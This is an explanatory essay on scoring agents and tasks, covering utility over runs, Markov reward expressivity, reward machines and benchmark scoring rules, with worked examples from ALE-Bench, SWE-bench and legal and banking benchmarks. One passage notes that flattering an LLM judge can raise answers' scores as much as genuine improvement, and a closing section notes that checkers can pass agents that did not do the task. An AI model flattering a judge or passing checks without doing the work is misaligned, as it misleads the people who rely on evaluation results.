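Wooldridge's textbook distinguishes between assigning numbers to individual states and assigning them to whole runs. Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014) follow the textbook in their lecture slides, *Multiagent Systems*, and begin with a function that gives a number to every state of the environment. This function doesn't settle how good a whole run is, which could be the value of its worst state, its best state or the average of its states.

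These rules can disagree. One heated room might be comfortable all day except for one freezing hour, while another is slightly too cool all day. The first room may have the higher average score, but the second has the higher minimum. The alternative is to assign a number directly to the whole run, as Goodwin does with histories. The task's author can then use any of these rules, or one that can't be computed from the values of separate states.

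Tileworld, a simulated grid used to study agents, has a score of this kind. The grid contains tiles, obstacles and holes, and an agent can move in four directions and push tiles. Its goal is to push tiles into holes, which appear and disappear at random. The score of a run r is

u(r) = filled(r) / appeared(r)

Here filled(r) counts the holes that the agent fills during the run and appeared(r) counts all the holes that open up, so the score ranges from 0 to 1. Dividing partly corrects for luck, since some runs have more holes than others. An agent that fills 8 of 10 holes scores 0.8, and one that fills 15 of 20 scores 0.75. If each filled hole were instead worth one point, the second agent would score higher, 15 against 8.

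### The best agent that a machine can run

An environment with chance events can produce many different runs for the same agent. Nebel and colleagues define the agent's expected utility as the sum of u(r) over all its possible runs, weighted by the probability of each run. The optimal agent has the highest expected utility in that environment, though another agent may score higher on a particular run.

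This definition considers every function from runs to actions, including functions that no computer could carry out. For a more realistic standard, let AGₘ be the set of agents that a given machine m can implement. The bounded optimal agent for m is

the agent in AGₘ with the highest expected utility in the environment

In Tileworld, a program might find the shortest route to every hole but take so long that the holes disappear before it moves. On a slow computer, a cruder program that heads for the nearest hole could have the higher expected score. On a faster computer, the first program might do better. The best agent therefore depends on the machine as well as the task.

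When an agent scores low, comparing it with the bounded optimal agent for the same machine shows how much a better program could help. If the bounded optimal agent also scores low, changing the program alone will not help much. For any realistic task, the set AGₘ is far too large to search, so the best score anyone has achieved on the machine has to serve as an estimate of the bounded optimal agent's score.

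### Where the numbers come from

Nebel and colleagues list the origin of the numbers as a known problem with this approach. The classical answer is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives the numbers from a person's choices between gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state its four conditions for preferences between probability distributions over histories:

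- Completeness: for any two distributions, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the person faces the same chance of getting C instead in both cases.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

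If a person's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value is higher for whichever option the person prefers. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

Continuity also provides a way to measure the numbers. The best history gets 10 points and the worst gets 0. The person then chooses between an intermediate history for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If they find the two equally attractive when the gamble has a 60% chance of the best history, the intermediate history is worth 6 points. In the four-state example, agent A offers this gamble and agent B offers the certain 6 points, which is why the two agents are tied at p = 0.4.

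Few task scores come from such a procedure. If a score is the number of tests a program passes out of ten, averaging it assumes that six passes are as good as a 60% chance of ten passes and a 40% chance of none. But a program that passes six tests may be useless in practice, or it may need only a small repair.

The assumption matters even when everybody agrees on the order of the results. Replacing each score in the example with its square root changes no ranking within a state, but with four equally likely states, B now has the higher average, about 2.45 to A's 2.37. Such a change doesn't affect dominance. Comparing expected scores, however, makes sense only if the spacing between scores is meaningful. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that this spacing gets its meaning from the preferences the scores represent.

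One objection to the theorem is that people often violate its four conditions, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in a series of experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from how the person behaves in pursuing them. This reply defends the theorem as an account of rational goals, but it is less helpful to an author who has to obtain the numbers by asking people to choose.

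Specifying every number may also take too much information. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a lower bound on how much information a reward function must encode about a person's true preferences before a capable agent can safely maximise it, and concludes that the amount can be too large to be practical. The bound assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning one reveals nothing about another. Real preferences have patterns, since a person who dislikes one broken vase will probably dislike the next. A score that captures these patterns could therefore need much less information than the bound suggests.

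The distribution over starting states raises a similar problem. If the task's author knows how often each situation occurs in use, those frequencies can serve as the probabilities. Otherwise the author often weights all test cases equally, and the ranking then depends on how many cases of each kind the test includes. Suppose the four-state task gains a near copy of the fourth state, on which both agents score as before. Both agents then average 6. A second copy puts B ahead, 6 to 5. Publishing the scores for each state lets readers apply their own weights, and stating the threshold tells them that they only need to know whether p is above or below 0.4 to rank the agents.

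### Rewards paid step by step

Reinforcement learning is a way of training agents with a number, called a reward, after every step. The agent learns to make the total as high as possible. In the standard form, the reward R depends only on the latest state and action, and researchers call such a reward Markov. Later rewards usually count for less, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the total for a history is

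G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + ...

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. If a Markov reward could always supply this signal, a task's author could score each step and add up the results, without ever needing to score a history as a whole.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this idea mathematically. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it through rewards to a learning agent, Bob. Bob follows a policy, which is a rule that selects one action for each state. Alice's task can take three forms:

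- A set of acceptable policies. The rewards express the task if every acceptable policy has a higher expected total from the starting state than every other policy. A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to have equal totals.
- An order on policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. Alice can describe some policies as great, others as good, and others as bad.
- An order on trajectories of a fixed length, which are histories that include the actions. An example is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else a nearer subgoal in under twenty.

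For each form, they proved that there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward function can express. One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and Bob must choose a different action in each state. For example, Bob might walk back and forth between two rooms and press a red or a blue button in each. The button he presses has no effect on where he goes next. He may press red in the first room and blue in the second, or the reverse, but not the same colour in both.

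The reward function consists of four rewards, one for each colour in each room. The total for red-blue plus the total for blue-red equals the total for red-red plus the total for blue-blue, because each reward occurs once on each side. So no choice of rewards can give both acceptable policies higher totals than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, since it only changes the weight of each room. The same argument rules out a reward that puts the two mixed trajectories above the two uniform ones.

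In another of their examples, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The four acceptable policies are simple to describe, but no Markov reward ranks all four above every policy that mixes directions.

Abel and colleagues also found a fast method for deciding whether a suitable reward function exists in a finite environment. The method turns the task into a list of linear inequalities and returns the rewards if there is a solution. They applied it to small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each measurement. In nearly all conditions, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Randomly drawn sets may be stranger than the tasks people want done, so these shares don't show how often someone writing a real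 task will encounter the problem.

A task can also have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. Alice therefore has to know which environment Bob will work in before she can choose the rewards.

The answer also depends on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is just one desired policy, a Markov reward can always make that policy optimal by rewarding each action that agrees with it. They use the stronger requirement that the reward must rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the optimal one. Comparing agents also calls for the stronger requirement, since the agents are usually imperfect.

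Under this requirement, Skalse and Abate identify three kinds of task that Markov rewards mostly can't express. A single reward can express a task with several objectives only if the overall goal is a weighted sum of them. It can't express a strict priority, such as safety first and speed only as a tie-breaker, except in degenerate cases. A Markov reward also generally can't express aversion to risk, such as a preference for a certain total of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing. The third kind of task depends on what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. Someone who knows the environment can penalise the states with no way back, but no single reward function does this in every environment.

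These results limit step-by-step rewards more than they limit graded scores. A score for the whole history can give Bob 1 point if he presses different colours and 0 if he doesn't. Someone who is only comparing finished agents can use that score directly, but someone training an agent may need a reward at every step.

### Rewards that depend on history

One response is to let the reward depend on earlier events. A reward machine, which other researchers introduced in 2018, has a finite number of internal states and changes state as events occur. The reward at each step depends on these changes as well as on the environment's latest state and the agent's latest action. In the two-room task, a reward machine can record the colour Bob pressed in the first room and give 1 point if he presses the other colour in the second. A reward machine is the same kind of finite-state machine that can check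 a temporal-logic formula, with rewards added.

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) applies the idea to agents that carry out sequences of subtasks. An agent may reach the same state by two routes, and its designer may want the next subtask to depend on the route. A reward based only on the current state and action would be the same in both cases, but it can differ if it also takes the previous subtask as an input.

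In fact, any score for a whole history can become a series of step-by-step rewards if each reward may depend on the entire history so far. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t after a history h as the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

When these rewards are summed, the intermediate values cancel, leaving only the difference between the last and first values. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same construction for trajectories whose states record the full history.

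In Tileworld, for example, suppose an agent has filled 3 of 4 holes, so its score is 0.75. When a fifth hole appears, the score drops to 0.6, and the reward for that step is −0.15. If the agent then fills that hole, the score rises to 0.8 and the reward is +0.2. The rewards always add up to the current score, but calculating them requires counting both the holes that have appeared and the holes the agent has filled.

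This reply requires a lot of memory because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent can realistically learn from rewards that depend on all of them. A reward machine needs much less memory because it keeps only the facts that matter for the task, but it has a finite number of conditions, which limits it when the task involves counting. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025), the size of an ordinary reward machine for one such task grew in proportion to a number in the task description, while a machine that could store and compare numbers stayed the same size.

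Reward machines also can't express every task that temporal logic can. Subramani and colleagues show that with discounted rewards, a tiny change in an agent's policy can only make a tiny change in its expected total reward. Temporal logic can express the requirement that an agent never enter a forbidden state, with no time limit. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of entering it at each step will almost certainly do so eventually, so its probability of success is 0, while an agent that never takes the risk succeeds with probability 1. Discounted rewards can't capture this jump. This limitation disappears if the task ends after a fixed time, as in most benchmarks, because a tiny risk per step then causes only a small risk overall.

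Another way to extend rewards is to score several dimensions separately. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward with enough dimensions can pick out any set of deterministic policies, where a policy is acceptable if its total in each dimension reaches a minimum. Two dimensions are enough for one pass through Bob's two rooms. Each red press earns one red point, each blue press earns one blue point, and an acceptable policy must earn at least one of each. Pressing red twice fails because it earns no blue points. The method applies minimums to graded totals, so the final verdict is yes or no.

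### When a step-by-step reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues asked which preferences a Markov reward can represent, and found an exact answer. The preferences must meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that adding the same step t to the beginning of two histories multiply the difference in their value by a fixed factor γ(t), whichever two histories they are. The factor must lie between 0 and 1 and may vary with the step. If the preferences meet all five conditions, and only then, there are rewards and discount factors such that

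u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

In the equation, the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the remaining steps. A formal version of the theorem exists in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

The fifth condition explains why the two-room task has no Markov reward. Under this condition, an initial step can shrink the difference in value between two continuations, even to zero, but it can't reverse which one is better. The task violates the condition because blue is better than red in the second room after Bob presses red in the first, but red is better after he presses blue.

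Abel and colleagues gave another counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude it by assumption, because they compare policies by the histories those policies produce. This seems right for testing agents, because an observer has no grounds for scoring one agent higher than another if the two behave identically in every situation that can arise.

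Some tasks fail the fifth condition only because the state description leaves something out. Suppose an agent gets 0 or 1 point by chance and then chooses to add 0 or 1 more, and its designer strongly dislikes variation in the total. The agent should choose the opposite of what chance gave, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward can produce this behaviour if the state includes the first result, but not otherwise.

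Memory doesn't help when a goal violates one of the original four conditions, as goals with limits on averages do. Suppose a courier company wants to make as many deliveries as possible without losing money on average. Plan A makes 3 deliveries and breaks even. Plan B makes 5 but loses €1, so the company prefers A. Plan C makes 1 delivery and earns €1. An equal mixture of A and C averages 2 deliveries and earns €0.50, while an equal mixture of B and C averages 3 deliveries and breaks even. Both mixtures are allowed, so the company prefers the one with B. Mixing in C has reversed its preference between A and B, which violates independence.

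Bowling and colleagues use a similar but more abstract example to argue that such goals fall outside the reward hypothesis. One can conclude that the company's goal is irrational, or that independence is too strict a condition for some reasonable goals. The theorem is compatible with both views, but it implies that an author who chooses an expected score can't represent the company's preferences, because no function that scores histories one at a time can reproduce them.

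Subramani and colleagues, who compared 17 ways of specifying objectives, found the same limit for a simpler goal. Suppose an agent should produce a certain history with a probability of at least 0.5, and any higher probability is no better. If that history scores higher than the alternatives, the expected score keeps rising as the probability passes 0.5, and if it doesn't, the score gives the agent no reason to reach 0.5. An evaluator can still test for the goal by running many attempts, estimating the probability and comparing it with the threshold. No single attempt can pass or fail this test, because it applies to the agent's whole distribution of histories.

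## Which kind of scoring tells agents apart

A graded score can keep differences that a yes/no criterion discards, but it doesn't necessarily rank agents better. A benchmark has a limited number of tasks, so if two agents average 71 and 72 points, the gap may come from luck on a few of them. A scoring rule can tell agents apart only if the gaps between them are large compared with this chance variation, and finer scoring can increase the variation as well as the gaps.

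One way to compare scoring rules is to apply them to the same attempts, so any change in the ranking must come from the rule. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, did this with published results from eight benchmarks. On three, they examined how well pass/fail results rank the leading agents. The other five record a quantity for each attempt, such as a program's speed, which let them try several rules.

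### Tiers of tied agents

Dong and colleagues sort agents into tiers, which are groups whose members can't be distinguished from the group's leader on the benchmark. The agent with the best score leads the first tier. Each agent further down the ranking joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it leads a new tier. To find out how large a gap luck alone can produce, they repeatedly shuffle the agents' names within each task. The procedure keeps the chance of any false split at about 5%.

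On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, the top ten agents' scores spanned 19.2 percentage points in September 2024 and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed a single tier, with no significant difference between any of the 45 possible pairs. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed a single tier. The later SWE-bench leaders still had room to improve, since each solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks, and 9% of the tasks were solved by none of them.

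Errors by the checker add to the uncertainty. Dong and colleagues applied stricter tests from other researchers, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing repairs on SWE-bench Verified. The share ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, while neighbours on the leaderboard typically differ by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Correcting the results reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs with different scores. But deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8, so the order of neighbours was already mostly noise. The stricter tests helped to identify the leading group, shrinking the first tier among the top 30 agents from 23 members to five.

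### The same attempts under different scores

ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution to an optimisation problem. Its official score, the average contest performance, separates the top ten models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues rescored the same attempts as pass/fail, with the pass mark at the median human contestant's result. This put all ten models in one tier, because five passed 39 of the 40 problems and the rest passed almost as many.

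Giving partial credit up to the pass mark, which is the median human's score, but none above it still put all the agents in one tier, because nearly half of all attempts had already beaten that human. When Dong and colleagues also gave credit above the mark, the agents again separated into three tiers. The same happened when attempts below the mark scored zero and only the margin above it counted. With 40 tasks, the exact number of tiers is uncertain, but in repeated random samples of the tasks, giving credit above the mark produced at least two tiers 99.6% of the time, while the pass mark alone never produced more than one.

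The other benchmarks don't all show this pattern:

| Benchmark | Attempts that beat the reference | Official score | Pass/fail | Partial credit, capped at the reference | Credit above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 47.8% | 3 tiers | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster existing software) | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
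| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8% | pass/fail | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's software and research tasks | 3.7% | pass/fail | 3 | 3 | not available |

MLE-bench's official score is how often an agent wins a medal in contests from the website Kaggle. This pass/fail score separated the top ten agents into four tiers, while both graded scores separated them into only three. Few attempts beat the reference, a gold medal, so extra credit for beating it added little. The contests' own measures also occasionally produce extreme values, which add noise to an average.

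On SWE-fficiency, the official continuous score did worst. It put all seven models in one tier, while a pass mark at the human expert's speed separated them into four. The official score is a harmonic mean, which small values dominate. Suppose an agent matches the expert on nine tasks, scoring 1 on each, and scores 0.1 on the tenth. Its harmonic mean is 0.53. If it becomes twice as fast on the nine tasks, the ordinary average rises from 0.91 to 1.81, but the harmonic mean rises only to 0.69. An agent's rank therefore depends heavily on its few worst tasks, and a continuous score like this can tell agents apart less well than a simple pass mark.

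### Higher pass marks and several pass marks

When most agents pass, benchmark developers usually make the test harder. Dong and colleagues simulated this on ALE-Bench by raising the pass mark on the same tasks. They split the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 later ones. When the pass mark was the contest winner's result, the top ten later models separated into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every task. A mark chosen to separate the earlier models left the top ten later models in one tier. Each mark distinguished models only within a limited range of ability, and moving the mark shifted that range. Choosing a different mark for each task, so that half the earlier models passed, didn't widen the range.

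Unlike real new versions of a benchmark, this experiment adds no new tasks. It also uses only one benchmark, and the release dates of 63 of the later models are estimates. The 32 with verifiable dates gave the same result, forming one tier when scored by the median-human mark and three when the score gave credit above that mark.

Using several pass marks at once avoids the problem. In the earlier example, where one robot delivers a parcel in 10 minutes and another in 55, marks at 15, 30 and 60 minutes would give the first robot three passes and the second one pass. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) proposed this as a substitute for utility functions in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*. The agent is given several pass/fail tasks at once, such as reaching a goal before time 1 and before time 2, and is asked to accomplish as many as possible. As more marks are added, the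 share passed gets closer to a continuous score.

The ALE-Bench results support this. With six marks per task, the earlier top ten formed two tiers and the later top ten formed three, the same as under the continuous score that Dong and colleagues recommend. No model scored zero on every task. Choosing between yes/no and graded scoring is therefore partly a matter of how many marks to use.

Even adding just a second pass mark can distinguish agents that pass equally often at the first. Suppose agent A's results average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, agent B's average 80 with a standard deviation of 20, and both follow a bell curve. With a pass mark of 60, both agents pass 84% of the time, because 60 is one standard deviation below each average. With a second mark at 80, A passes 16% of the time and B passes 50%.

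Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, proved a general form of this for language models that judge answers against several criteria. Stretching all the hidden scores on a criterion away from the pass mark, or squeezing them towards it, changes no pass/fail verdict. If the scores follow a joint bell-curve distribution, adding a third grade between pass and fail is enough to rule out such a stretch. Cole fitted a model of this kind to one judge with seven criteria on two sets of mathematics and science problems, then stretched each criterion's scores by half. The pass/fail verdicts were identical in all 14 cases, but with three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test would detect the change at least 96.5% of the time. The test assumed exact knowledge of both score distributions, which an evaluator wouldn't have. Cole's model also did not fit a third set of problems,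 on health.

A scale with more grades doesn't help if the judge rewards something other than quality. Flattering the judge may raise an answer's scores on every criterion in the same proportions as improving the answer would. Cole shows that even continuous scores can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to check the answers by other means.

### Credit above the reference solution

To give credit above a reference, an evaluator has to decide how much each further improvement is worth. Dong and colleagues derive their score from two requirements. Let J be the quantity that the task measures, such as running time, and let J_base be its value for a weak baseline. First, the score shouldn't change if somebody measures in minutes instead of seconds, so it can depend only on the ratio x = J/J_base. Second, successive improvements should add up: if one change halves the running time and another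 halves it again, the score for both should be the sum of the two separate scores. In symbols,

f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

The only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are multiples of the logarithm, f(x) = k log x. Dong and colleagues choose k separately for each task so that the reference solution scores 1. They also set a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3:

s = min(3, max(0, log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)))

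An attempt that fails the task's basic acceptance check scores 0, regardless of its speed. Suppose the baseline program takes 100 seconds, the expert's takes 50, and the agent's takes 25. The agent's score is log(0.25)/log(0.5) = 2, because it halved the time twice and the expert halved it once. A pass mark at 50 seconds would give both the agent and the expert 1. If the agent's program took 5 seconds, the formula would give 4.32, but the score would be capped at 3.

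The maximum prevents one task from dominating the average. On one SWE-fficiency task, the expert made the program only 1.001 times as fast. Without a maximum, an agent that doubled the program's speed would score about 693 on that task. The maximum of 3 is a convention, but it affected only 4% of attempts on ALE-Bench, and changing or removing it did not change the later models' three tiers.

A simpler score would measure the distance from the baseline on a linear scale. On ALE-Bench, 79% of such a score came from the top 5% of tasks, compared with 11% for the logarithmic score. Scoring each attempt by its percentile among other agents' attempts avoids extreme values, but adding or removing agents reversed the order of up to a third of the pairs.

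The second requirement is also a value judgement. It treats a cut from 100 seconds to 50 as worth as much as a cut from 2 seconds to 1, and someone waiting for the program might disagree. The logarithm needs a quantity with a natural zero. For other quantities, including many Kaggle measures, Dong and colleagues recommend equal steps with the same minimum and maximum.

Many existing tasks have no quantity to grade. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, only 18 of the 89 tasks have checkers that measure a quantity and compare it with a threshold. For example, one task asks the agent to speed up a slow database query, and its checker times the new query but reports only whether it is fast enough. Dong and colleagues found no tasks with such checkers in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified (desktop software use) and τ²-bench (simulated customer service).

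They ran 13 of the 18 tasks again with checkers that print the measurement, and four models made three attempts at each task. Pass/fail results tied Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although their work differed greatly. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, every attempt by these three models passed, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. Differences on single tasks didn't produce a clear overall ranking. The measurements separated four of the six pairs of models, one more than pass/fail did. The additional pair was Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the measurements no longer separated them when only passing attempts counted.

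Agents with the same pass rate can also differ in cost. Six of the tied top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 logged their use of tokens, the units of text that models process and developers bill for. One agent's median attempt used 7.3 times as many tokens as another's. Among the four agents with list prices, the median cost ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. Dong and colleagues report cost separately because a score combining it with performance would mostly rank agents by cost. On ALE-Bench, such a score tended to rank the later models in the reverse order of their human contest ratings.

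### Fewer attempts with partial credit

Every attempt on a real robot takes time and supervision, so robotics researchers have reason to want informative scores. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) compares two robot-control programs using records from an earlier study. One program was trained on a broad range of data before being trained on the task, while the other was trained from scratch on that task alone. The records included pass/fail results and partial credit for six to eight equally weighted subtasks, which were chosen before the trials.

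Their statistical test looks at attempts in pairs, one by each program, and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It keeps a running number X that starts at 1 and changes after each pair:

new X = X · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and the old program, between 0 and 1, and ξ controls how much X changes in response to them. If the new program isn't better, X has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the test stops at 20 and the new program is judged better. When both programs fail a task, pass/fail scoring leaves X unchanged. Partial credit still changes X if one program completed seven subtasks and the other only two, so the test can finish sooner.

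Across five tasks in simulation, the comparison took 598 attempts with partial credit and 1,280 with pass/fail results, using the most efficient test available for pass/fail. A pass/fail version of Snyder and colleagues' own test took 1,488. Across five other tasks on real robots, the totals were 286 with partial credit, 376 with the most efficient pass/fail test, and 388 with the pass/fail version of their own test. The difference varied by task. For putting fruit away in simulation, partial credit needed 10 attempts per program and pass/fail needed 40. For setting up breakfast on real robots, they needed 12 and 15. In an apple-cutting task, partial credit gave a result after 29 attempts per program, while pass/fail was still undecided at the limit of 50. Neither kind of score gave a result for replacing a bicycle rotor on a real robot or turning an object upside down in simulation.

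However, the partial-credit test shows which program makes more progress on average, and that program could still finish the task less often. The saving is real if the researcher cares about progress itself, or if there is evidence that progress predicts completion.

### Large changes in scores, small changes in order

Dong and colleagues asked whether a score separates agents beyond chance. Another question is whether different scoring rules rank agents differently. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) collected 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks. For the three benchmarks whose records contained several checks per task, they rescored each attempt in three ways: by whether it passed every check, by the share of checks it passed, and by whether it passed at least half.

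| Benchmark | Every check | Average share of checks | At least half | Rank correlation, every check and average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey's legal tasks | 0.17% | 29.27% | 30.28% | 0.975 |
| τ²-bench | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 0.986 |

On the legal tasks, the average share of checks passed was more than 170 times the strict pass rate, but the agents' order hardly changed. With only five agents, as on these tasks, a rank correlation of 0.975 (1 means identical orders) results if one scoring rule ties two agents that the other separates and the orders otherwise agree. Krsteski and colleagues warn that they compared too few agents to show how scoring rules affect rankings in general.

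A high rank correlation shows that two scoring rules put agents in nearly the same order, but not whether the gaps between agents are larger than chance would produce. On ALE-Bench, the order of the later models under the median-human mark agreed well with human contest ratings (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that mark couldn't separate the top ten.

Results from larger sets of agents on the legal tasks show where each rule compresses the scores. The legal technology company Harvey wrote the tasks and keeps 120 of them private. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), 13 of the 28 models tested by July 2026 completed none of the private tasks under the strict rule, so it couldn't rank them. Among the top models, the strict rule separated the scores more than the average share of criteria did. The leading model completed 14.2% of the tasks and the runners-up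 7.5%, while the average shares of criteria for the leader and the next best model were 93.6% and 91.1%.

By November, newer models had improved on both measures. The leaderboard in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) uses a revised version of the private tasks. The eight models that passed the most criteria passed between 94.6% and 96.3% of them and completed between 16.3% and 27.1% of the tasks. The two measures also ranked some models differently. Qwen 4 Max passed more criteria than Muse Ember (95.7% against 95.5%) but completed fewer tasks (21.3% against 25.0%).

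Requiring every criterion to pass magnifies small differences between agents. Harvey's tasks have about 60 criteria on average. If each criterion passed independently with probability 0.963, all 60 would pass about 10% of the time, compared with about 4% at 0.946. Real failures cluster in particular tasks, so the actual completion rates are higher. The strict rule spreads scores further apart but also makes them noisier, so it doesn't necessarily rank the leaders more reliably. With 120 tasks, a completion rate of 25% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gap between the leader's 27.1% and Muse Ember's 25.0% could easily be due to chance.

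### When half-finished work is worthless

Harvey's reason for the strict rule is practical rather than statistical. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task in which the agent reports on the contracts of a company that somebody wants to buy and has to find the clauses that take effect when the company changes hands. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete". Either missing risk could change the price or force the lawyers to repeat the analysis before the sale.

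*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a banking benchmark, contains an even clearer case. One task requires an agent to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. One partner is also due to receive an unpaid debt of $275, which counts towards her share. In fifteen attempts, the agent left the debt out of the calculation, so she received $165 too much and the other two partners received too little. The total was right and over 99% of the money went to the right people, but the task was still not done because two partners were short of money.

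In another Bank-World task, the customer wants to keep some money for payroll but hasn't said how much. An agent that guesses the correct $6,000 without asking still fails, because it moved the money without an instruction.

Partial credit can also reward competent work on the wrong problem. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models notice what kind of problem they face. In one task, an employee's poor performance seems to call for a formal improvement plan, but the files show that the employee is a protected whistleblower. A model that misses this and writes an excellent plan has made matters worse. An attempt therefore scores zero if it fails any core criterion. Attempts that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria, which an ordinary average would have credited. The best of 16 models passed the core criteria on 27.9% of the tasks. Among attempts that passed, quality was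 similar across models, at around 83%, so models differed mainly in how often they passed the core criteria.

These arguments support mandatory requirements, but they don't show that every requirement should be mandatory. In a legal report, a wrong heading matters less than a missed risk. In KWBench and Bank-World, an attempt that fails an essential requirement scores zero, and one that meets all of them can earn partial credit for the rest. The logarithmic score above does the same with its acceptance check.

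Bank-World also allows a direct comparison of strict and partial credit. Four models each made 200 attempts at tasks without further instructions from a user. Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 against 0.438) but completed fewer tasks in full (38.5% against 42.0%). Gemini earned partial credit in 28 attempts and Opus in only 4. The uncertainty is too large to conclude that either model is better on either measure. Rupawalla found that GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model on these tasks, had a statistically secure lead over two rivals in average score but over only one in full completions. Partial credit therefore separated one more pair of models than strict credit did, even with mandatory requirements.

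### Choosing the weights

Giving partial credit requires deciding how much each part of a task is worth. Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the author divided up the task, as it does with equally weighted starting states. If a travel booking has ten equally weighted criteria and one of them is the correct date, a booking for the wrong day can score 90%. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an answer earns credit repeatedly for the same thing because the criteria overlap. In its example, one answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer opening hours, but a less informative answer scores higher because its single recommendation satisfies three similar criteria.

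Experts can set the weights instead, and their choices can be tested. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests asking a panel which criteria are essential and checking whether the weights follow the same order. It also measures the highest score an attempt can get after failing an essential criterion. If all weights are positive and add up to 1, this maximum is 1 minus the smallest weight of any essential criterion. An attempt can therefore score 95% despite failing an essential criterion that carries 5% of the weight. This maximum can reveal a badly chosen weight, but not how much each criterion should count, which depends on who will use the work.

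In practice, rankings may be less sensitive to weights than these examples suggest. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, weights its criteria 1, 3, 5 or 10 according to professional judgement. The ranking of models stayed fairly stable when this scale was replaced with three others, one of which ran up to 100, and when the weight of one category at a time was tripled. *PPTBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on making editable slides, rescored 36 agent configurations under four other scoring policies. Equal weights reversed the order of 1 of the 630 pairs of configurations, and the largest change, which concerned how much of a slide a fault affects, reversed 9. The top five stayed the same under every policy. However, these recalculations kept the outcomes of the mandatory requirements fixed, so they tested only the weights of the remaining details.

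Reversals are most likely between agents with nearly equal scores, which are often the ones a buyer is choosing between. Krsteski and colleagues recommend publishing the result of every check alongside the final score. A buyer can then apply different weights, or make a requirement mandatory, without paying for new attempts.

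## Whether a passing result means the task was done

Yes/no criteria and graded scores both measure what the task's author wrote down, which may differ from what the author wanted. A checker may pass an agent that didn't do the task or fail one that did, and better pass marks or weights won't fix either fault. Some of these faults are in the task itself, so the author can find them before testing any agent.

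### Goodwin's categories of task

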